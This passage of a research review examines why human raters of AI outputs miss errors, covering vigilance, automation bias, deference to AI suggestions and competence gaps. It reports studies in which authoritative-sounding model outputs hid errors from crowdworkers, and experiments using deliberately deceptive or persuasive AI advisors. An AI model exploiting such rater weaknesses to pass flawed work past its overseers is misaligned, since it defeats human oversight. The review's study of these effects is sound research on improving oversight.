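A fully attentive rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss nine faults in ten when only 1% of outputs are faulty, because an output that looks a little odd is still probably fine. The company may mind a missed fault far more than a false alarm, but unless its instructions or pay reflect this, the rater has no reason to lower the threshold for flagging a fault. A high miss rate on rare faults is therefore poor evidence that raters are lazy.

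The low-prevalence effect can depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose further when experimenters told searchers after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards or matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. Without feedback, the reverse can happen when people sort items into categories. As examples of a category become rare, people start to include items they would earlier have left out. Raters often work without feedback, so one who flags harmful outputs from a model that rarely produces them might start flagging mild ones, which would look more like zeal than disengagement.

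The effect can occur without feedback, though, and mind-wandering may explain much of it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, at home and at their own pace. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and the rare-target group reported more mind-wandering on displays that contained a target. Once the statistical model included mind-wandering, the target's rarity added little to its predictions of who would miss it.

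The models that left out rarity did only slightly better than those that included it, so Dewis and colleagues don't rule out an effect of rarity itself. They also didn't control when people's minds wandered, so tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses. But participants whose minds had wandered made more false alarms as well as more misses, and a higher threshold alone would have reduced the false alarms. At least some of the misses therefore seem to come from inattention.

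When the display contained no target, people whose minds were wandering took slightly longer to respond than people who were concentrating. A company that searches its logs for fast responses to find disengaged raters would miss someone who stares at an answer for two minutes while thinking about something else.

### Steady machines and busy people

People did all the work themselves in the search experiments, but in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people shared the work with an automated routine. In a flight simulation on a PC, participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while the routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. They worked for four 30-minute sessions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for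 others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so people may become less watchful even when the machine they supervise is far from perfect. A company could perhaps keep raters more alert by mixing outputs from strong and weak models in the same batch.

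When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment depended on having something else to do. Participants may have moved their attention to the tasks that needed it, which is reasonable while the routine works. A rater with one answer on the screen and nothing else to attend to is closer to the participants who only monitored, while one who works at home with a phone on the desk, or who has to score an answer on a dozen scales, is closer to those who had other tasks.

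Later experiments add two complications. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and didn't follow later changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their own performance. A rater who forms a good opinion of a model in the first week may therefore be slow to revise it. French aerospace researchers expected people's minds to wander more when automation was more reliable, but in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* they found no such effect. They tested only 16 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

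### Second in line behind a robot

A person may also try less hard because somebody else is doing the same job. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task and when the contributions overlap. Raters often work in these conditions. If five of them label the same pair and the company takes a majority vote, each may assume the other four will get it right.

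Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also loaf when they work with a machine. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five defects in the last 80.

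Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups did not differ reliably in how much of the boards they uncovered or how long they searched, although Cymek and colleagues had predicted that the robot's partners would search less. Both groups also reported trying hard. The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept up the routine of looking but processed less of what they saw.

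This interpretation matters for rating because it describes a disengaged person whose records look diligent, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference is about one defect per person, and the test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, though the predicted direction may justify the one-sided test that Cymek and colleagues seem to have used. There are also other explanations. Students who worked alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, so they had more practice. Those with a partner had looked at 240 boards with nothing left to find. Such extremely low prevalence could have raised their threshold for reporting a defect without any loss of attention.

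Results with human partners are somewhat clearer. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first was almost always right, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to compensate for a poor one. If machines have the same effect, raters would have worked harder on the error-prone chatbots of a few years ago than they do on current models.

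### Radiologists and a machine's verdict

In breast cancer screening, cancers are rare, the machine is usually right and readers vary widely in ability. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

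| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but experience made hardly any difference when it was correct. A company that tested its raters only on items where the AI was right would conclude that they were all about equally good.

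People seem to defer more when their own judgment is weaker, as the economic rule implies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans in which an AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these cases unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

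Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

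The researchers used eye-tracking to look for a loss of effort. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That 6% drop in how often their eyes settled on something seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Perhaps they looked at the tumor and took the absence of a warning as evidence that it was harmless, which would be deference more than a loss of effort.

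When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, the readers still cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy patient whom six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI and only two with it, although the tool had marked three regions. The readers may have been reassured by its low suspicion scores for those regions, all 35% or lower. A rater who uses an AI fact-checker could be similarly reassured and mistakenly treat every sentence it didn't highlight as verified.

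Both mammography experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, because the researchers wanted enough errors to study, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI helps overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient if the tool marks the right areas but could lead them to miss cancers it leaves unmarked.

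### Boredom after working with AI

Working with AI may also make people less motivated when they next work without it. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues, in which 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both alone. After switching from ChatGPT to unaided work, participants reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom.

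The researchers think people felt less in charge of the result and so less connected to the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that giving people a passive role early in creative work can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of what they produce.

These findings apply most directly to raters who alternate between tasks, for example by editing a chatbot's draft and then judging two answers unaided. They are a weaker guide to people who only rate, because the participants lost a creative role that such raters never had. The 11% and 20% figures also measure feelings, and a bored rater may still be careful, particularly if their job depends on it.

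### How rating differs from watching

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, but an AI answer stays on the screen until the rater clicks, so a rater whose attention lapses briefly can reread it. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Fleck and Mitroff, whom Dewis and colleagues cite, found in 2007 that searchers rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their responses. But *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* notes that performance can decline over time even when people can confirm and correct their answers, and searchers in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues missed rare targets while working at their own pace. Being able to look again presumably helps only when a rater is paying enough attention to suspect a mistake.

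The low-prevalence effect also depends on the form of the question. It requires a response that means "nothing here", which observers give more readily as targets become rare. Raters who check single outputs for errors or harmful content can give that response, but raters who compare two answers have to choose one or call a tie, and if the order is random, the better answer is on the left about half the time. Raters comparing answers can still stop looking for rare faults within them, but they can't simply approve everything.

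Fatigue and boredom seem likely to carry over to both kinds of rating. The decrement usually appears over tens of minutes to hours, and rating shifts can easily last that long. It would be risky to assume the effects are the same size, however, since reading two essays takes more thought than watching a clock hand.

A more basic difference is that most of these experiments used targets that anyone could recognize. They show that people who can detect a fault sometimes stop detecting it, but they don't test whether people stop trying because they can't. The radiology experiments come closest to testing this, since the readers varied in skill, but they mainly measured deference.

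The two problems may still be connected. Suppose that 20% of a model's legal answers contain an error and that a rater can recognize one error in four. The rater then finds errors in only 5% of the answers, so errors seem rare even though they are common. If rarity makes people raise their thresholds or let their minds wander, a competence gap could cause disengagement even in a rater who never feels that the task is beyond them. But apparent rarity could also make raters search more carefully. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback may take a long run of "nothing here" answers as a sign that they are missing something.

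### Planting faults

If people miss faults because faults are rare, one remedy is to add some. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which superimposes X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs on images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Gold questions in crowdwork serve a similar purpose, as would the sentinel tasks that Yin and colleagues propose.

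Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what planting faulty outputs can achieve. Take 10,000 ordinary outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and a rater with the sensitivity assumed in the earlier example. The rater should set the threshold at 3.3 and would catch about 10 of the 100 faults, with about 5 false alarms. If the company plants 1,000 more faulty outputs, the overall share of faults rises to 10%, and a rater who notices this should lower the threshold to 2.1. The rater then catches about 46 of the original faults but also flags about 177 sound outputs. Planting makes the rater more willing to flag outputs but no better at telling good ones from bad, so someone has to check the flagged outputs.

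Laboratory results are consistent with this. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That method placed short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. Detection improved, but false alarms also increased. Searchers kept their lower threshold for reporting a target after the bursts ended, probably because they had judged how common targets were from the only trials with feedback.

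*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn and tests inserted probe trials as a remedy. Other researchers have changed the feedback instead of the targets. Some told searchers they had missed targets that were never there, which also lowered the searchers' threshold for reporting a target. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a mammogram task so much that the participants began to report too many cancers. A company would struggle to treat its raters this way for long, since they would have good reason to object if they found out.

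The case for planting faults to counter inattention is stronger than the threshold example implies. An occasional fault breaks up the monotony, and a rater who knows that some faults are deliberate has a reason to keep looking. The experiments on motivation make this plausible, though they don't measure how many real threats the airport systems help to catch.

The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective, and screeners might learn to spot signs of projection rather than real threats. Similarly, a company can easily swap a date or reverse a conclusion in a text, but a rater who catches these faults may still approve a subtly invalid proof.

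## Experiments in which people check an AI's suggestions

Radiologists often followed an AI's suggestion when it was wrong. Other researchers have given people AI suggestions about job applicants, company reports and recorded conversations, which are closer than medical images to what raters see. Several also measured how long people spent on each item. These times help distinguish people who stopped looking from those who looked but trusted the AI anyway or couldn't tell whether it was right.

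### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test the model in which recruiters work only when the machine's recommendation is uncertain, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer.

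Some recruiters worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew from their instructions which AI they had. All the recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with whatever help they had been assigned, learning after each one whether they had been right. Only the last 32 applications, which came without feedback, counted. Recruiters had to click buttons to open the sections of an application, so the website could record their clicks as well as their time.

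The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
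| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than everybody else, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It seems more accurate to say that this worse AI slowed people down than to say, as Dell'Acqua does, that recruiters with the better AI fell asleep at the wheel. Recruiters with the better AI spent nearly as long as those with no AI and opened just as many sections. The difference in clicks between the two AI groups was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), which suggests that the slower recruiters mostly spent longer on the same information.

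The better AI did not lead to reliably worse decisions. The 75% and 85% groups differed by one percentage point in right decisions, which is well within chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the last column, a score that also takes confidence into account, is closer to significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with controls for experience and initial accuracy). A right decision earns from 6 points (no confidence) to 10 (extreme confidence), and a wrong one from 5 down to 1. One more right decision in every hundred can therefore add at most 0.09 to the average, so more than half of the 0.21-point gap must come from confidence. Recruiters with the worse AI were apparently better at knowing when they were right.

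The group with the almost perfect AI fits the economic model least well. These recruiters knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, so under the model they should have copied it. Instead they opened as many sections as recruiters without AI and overruled about 15% of the recommendations, nearly always wrongly. They may have overrated their own judgment, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, or felt that a client who pays for an hour's work expects a full hour.

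The column for following the AI may measure something stricter than simple agreement. If it measures simple agreement, recruiters who agreed with the 75% AI on 53% of applications and were right on 75% must have accepted about 69% of its right recommendations and only about 5% of its wrong ones. People who were right 72% of the time unaided are unlikely to have rejected about 95% of the wrong recommendations.

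Most of the 75% AI's advantage over the 85% AI came from experienced recruiters. Among those who reported considerable experience in hiring, the 75% AI raised the confidence-weighted score by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.06. Among the rest, the figures were 0.12 and 0.07. But the almost perfect AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by only 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the rest, presumably because experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule it.

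### Would more deference have helped?

Collins argues that these recruiters, if anything, intervened too much. Those who used the 85% AI were right about 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points compared with the AI alone. With the 75% AI, recruiters' interventions made no net difference to accuracy. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

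That advice suits an employer who only wants good decisions, but not a company that collects ratings to improve an AI, because the company would learn nothing new from labels copied from the AI.

A second objection is that the two AIs' descriptions differed in more than the percentage. The better AI was described as having performed "very well", made "a few" mistakes and been right in the "vast majority" of cases, and the worse one as having performed "well", made "some" mistakes and been right in the "large majority". Collins suspects that people react in much the same way to 75% and 85%, so the words may have had more effect than the numbers. If so, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. Practice can't have taught recruiters much about the difference, because the expected number of errors over eight applications was two for the worse AI and 1.2 for the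 better one.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about time and effort, which seems right. Recruiters spent longer on each application when they believed the AI was less reliable, whichever part of the description led them to believe this. The difference fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored task to about 8 in the second.

But the extra time improved accuracy very little. Recruiters who spent 30 seconds on an application with an AI's help were correct about three-quarters of the time, no better than the AI alone and only slightly better than recruiters who spent 20 seconds without one. They may have already learned all that a short application can reveal about someone's mathematical ability, in which case more effort could not have helped.

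Popular accounts have made stronger claims. Collins quotes Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, although the estimates put those with the better AI slightly ahead. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and doesn't mention that the share of correct decisions did not reliably differ.

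### Errors that take more than a careful look

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables. They included both errors that were plain to anyone who looked and harder ones.

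The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Participants who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the correct value or could move on. Half the participants could win a bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

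People judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, only moderately better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every one. Their accuracy depended heavily on what was wrong with the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelled value, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Wrong: value for another year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Wrong: value that broke the task's rules | 31% |
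| Right, but confirming it took specialist knowledge | 21% |

Anyone who compares the suggestion with the table can catch a misspelled value. But a value that breaks the rules, such as a figure that covers only part of the company, still appears in the right place in the table, so a participant who found the number and stopped there would approve it. The rules were on every screen. Some of the people who missed these errors may not have read them, and others may have read them without understanding them.

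In the last row, nearly four in five people rejected a correct suggestion from the AI. Laziness and trust don't easily explain this, because everyone would have been right if they had accepted the suggestion blindly, and about half would have been right if they had guessed. The people who rejected it seem to have formed their own view and got it wrong, probably because they didn't know that there are two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers were unlikely to know this.

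The time records also suggest that people were trying. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Harder tables took slightly longer, except for the two with by far the lowest accuracy. People sped up from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the rest, but that could be due to practice. Some participants may have rushed, however. Although the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors after controlling for people's characteristics.

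Participants rejected fewer suggestions if they had to enter the correct value. The paper's abstract presents this as reduced engagement, and they did let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although the models with controls showed no difference in accuracy.

People may have reported fewer errors when they had to find the right value because they wanted to save effort. Another explanation is that looking for the right value tests an objection, and someone who can't find a better number may reasonably drop the objection. In terms of signal detection theory, the requirement raised people's threshold for reporting an error without making them worse at telling right from wrong values. A rating form that asks for a written explanation only when the rater reports a fault may have the same effect.

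Attitudes to AI had a clearer influence. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who were more skeptical of AI and automation judged more suggestions correctly because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a tendency to reject suggestions would raise participants' scores even if they were no better at spotting errors. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same tendency might have lowered the skeptics' accuracy, much as experienced recruiters gained less from the almost perfect AI.

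### Suggestions that save no time

In both of these experiments, the AI was either right or wrong, but much rating work asks for judgments on which careful people can differ. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowdworkers for such a task. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Annotators identified which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or not wanting to catch the virus, appeared in each excerpt. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

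Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a line of text, in a similar line that said the suggestions came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to speed people up. The assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the increase.

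Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions weren't faster, but they adopted most of them. A majority of annotators chose a given suggested theme 40% of the time when they worked unaided and 81% to 87% of the time when they saw the suggestions. All five annotators chose it 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form had highlighted it in advance. Annotators who saw the suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to simple test questions were wrong, with no reliable difference between the groups, so the assisted annotators hadn't stopped reading altogether.

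This is deference only if people agreed because the source seemed competent, which isn't certain. Annotators rated suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the screen attributed them to AI. They may have anchored, staying close to the first plausible answer they saw. The suggestions may also have reminded them of themes that are easy to overlook in a list of 20. GPT-4's answers matched those of Llama, another language model, more closely than either model's answers matched those of unaided people. The models may have identified themes that people missed, or they may have made the same mistakes.

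Either way, the suggestions made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the themes people chose and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because the human labels were closer to those answers.

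Seeing GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their decisions on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions as text found 19. A health department that read only the second set of labels might put far more effort into publishing statistics.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI will save them on simple tasks, and may get used to relying on it even when it saves neither. A company therefore can't assume that raters who take a normal amount of time are thinking independently.

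### Who would have been right alone?

People showed little sign of rushing in any of these three experiments. Deference was most obvious among the theme annotators, who accepted most of the AI's suggestions, and weakest among the recruiters, who overruled even an AI they knew to be almost perfect. The emissions task provides the clearest evidence of inability, because people rejected a correct answer after looking at it for most of a minute.

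These experiments can't show whether people who accepted a wrong suggestion would have been right without it. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI. Schroeder and colleagues had one, but they had no correct answers to check its work against. Dell'Acqua had both, but doesn't report how recruiters without AI did on the applications that the AI got wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a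 short explanation.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and those who did followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The last figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If that loss fell entirely on the 53% who consulted it, their accuracy dropped by about 27 points. On that assumption, roughly a third of those who followed the wrong answer would otherwise have solved the puzzle. The other two-thirds would have been wrong even without the chatbot, either because they couldn't solve it or because they didn't think enough about it.

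So some people do give up a judgment they could have got right, but far fewer than follow the AI's wrong suggestions. Other reports of overreliance can overstate it in the same way. If a study counts how often people accept an AI's wrong answers but has no unaided group, its count includes people who would have made the same mistake without help.

Shaw and Nave also found that access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. With that error rate, skepticism was again a good policy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

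### Learning that an AI is unreliable

The recruiters could adjust to their AI because they were told how accurate it was. Participants in the emissions experiment had only their own impressions, and their later judgments did not depend on whether the first three suggestions had all been correct or all wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have held strong beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table on its own.

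Another possibility is that people didn't know the early suggestions were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. After each discussion, students learned the correct answer.

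Students trusted the advisor less when it had been wrong more often. In the fifth discussion, 95% adopted the answer of an advisor that had always been right, 80% that of one that had been right half the time, and 61% that of one that had always been wrong. It is remarkable that most students still believed an advisor they had seen fail four times in a row. However, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, so many didn't feel strongly about their own answer.

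Without feedback, people did not reliably follow helpful advisors more often than unhelpful ones. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got feedback followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time, while those who got none followed helpful advisors 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. These figures suggest that people rarely work out for themselves that an advisor is bad. They are a poor guide to how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people, because the researchers had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, even with false information.

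This may partly explain the result with the emissions tables, although many of the errors there were easy to see. It is a bigger problem when people rate outputs they can't check, because errors they don't notice can't reduce their trust.

People may do better when the evidence is in front of them and quick to check. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about a video, in some cases with a helpful or deceptive AI assistant. The helpful assistant saved them time. With the deceptive one, people took 1.5% longer than people without AI when the video was short, but 24% less time when it was long. The researchers suggest that some participants became suspicious and checked the video. If so, they seem to have checked less when checking took longer, as the economic models predict.

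### Paying people to disagree

The bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues think this could mean that participants were already doing their best, but few people would work much harder for such a small bonus. It was £0.75 and went to one person in ten, so it added an average of 7.5 pence to a payment of £1.95.

Larger and more certain rewards have had more effect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. So at least some people who would accept wrong advice without the payment and feedback are able to reject it.

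The experiment combined payment with feedback, so the improvement may not have come from greater effort. Participants who learned that they had just been misled would have had good reason to distrust the next answer, even if they didn't care about the 20 cents. Preference raters rarely get this kind of feedback. Even with payment and feedback, participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

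In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for an AI's advice much less often when they stood to gain or lose money. Higher stakes also made participants who had advice more willing to overrule it, which improved their accuracy.

AI advice also made participants less likely to say that they didn't know. They were allowed to give that answer, but those with advice almost never did, even when the advice was wrong. Higher financial stakes raised the rate slightly, but not to the level among people without advice. A rater who would have admitted to being unable to judge an answer may therefore give a definite label after seeing an AI's opinion. The company could have discarded an "I don't know" or sent the item to an expert, but it has no reason to treat the definite label differently from the rest.

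## Experiments in which people judge outputs they cannot easily verify

Preference raters usually judge one or two outputs without a verdict from an AI. If they can't check the content, they have to rely on something else.

### Half an hour with a search engine

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that outsiders couldn't find the answers on the web. According to Steel.dev, which publishes a guide to AI benchmarks, people with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with at least half an hour of unrestricted web access. *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, published by From the New World, describes these outsiders as PhD candidates in other subjects who had incentives to do well.

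Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If the outsiders either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers. A rater with the same knowledge, comparing a right answer with a wrong one, would pick the right one about 56% of the time. Even if raters spent half an hour of honest work on each pair, a company would learn very little from their labels.

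The outsiders' score exaggerates the competence gap on ordinary rating tasks, because the specialists wrote the questions so that outsiders would fail them. Raters also see the model's explanation, and may be able to check part of it. But models now do far better on these questions than the outsiders did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says that Vals no longer runs the test on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. An outsider who marked all of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct without reading them would be right about 96% of the time, and could hardly do better by trying to check them.

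### Sounding sure

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having language models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions. They instructed the models to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in some outputs, and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions then marked the errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

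| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because they seem to come from only 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is probably the difference between six errors and fourteen. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find. Even so, the authoritative outputs were almost certainly less accurate than the crowdworkers thought.

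It is harder to say whether the crowdworkers couldn't find the errors or didn't look for them. Some pairs included an output written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that the vast majority paid attention, but it takes only a glance to notice that an answer is about the wrong subject. The instructions also asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and their pay suggests that few did much of this. They received £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two outputs, check both for seven kinds of error and score their quality. Many facts in a how-to guide are easy to look up, so reduced effort could explain a good part of the result, and a confident tone may have made outputs seem less worth checking.

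Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in outputs written for a different prompt, though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good and then expect a bad one to contain errors.

Raters also seem to reward answers that look thorough. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators favored dense answers with many references, even if the references weren't credible or relevant. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people each made five choices between a response that contained a falsehood and one that was true but uninformative. They chose the false response in 273 of the 400 cases. This can be reasonable if they don't know which response is false, since they can see that the uninformative one is useless. The same preference would count against an answer like B in the tenant's deposit example, which says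 that the outcome depends on the circumstances.

### What raters believe about the model

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters judge an AI's behavior by imagining what it will do next, given how capable they think it is. Standard methods for learning from preferences assume that raters judge only what they see, or compare it with the best possible behavior.

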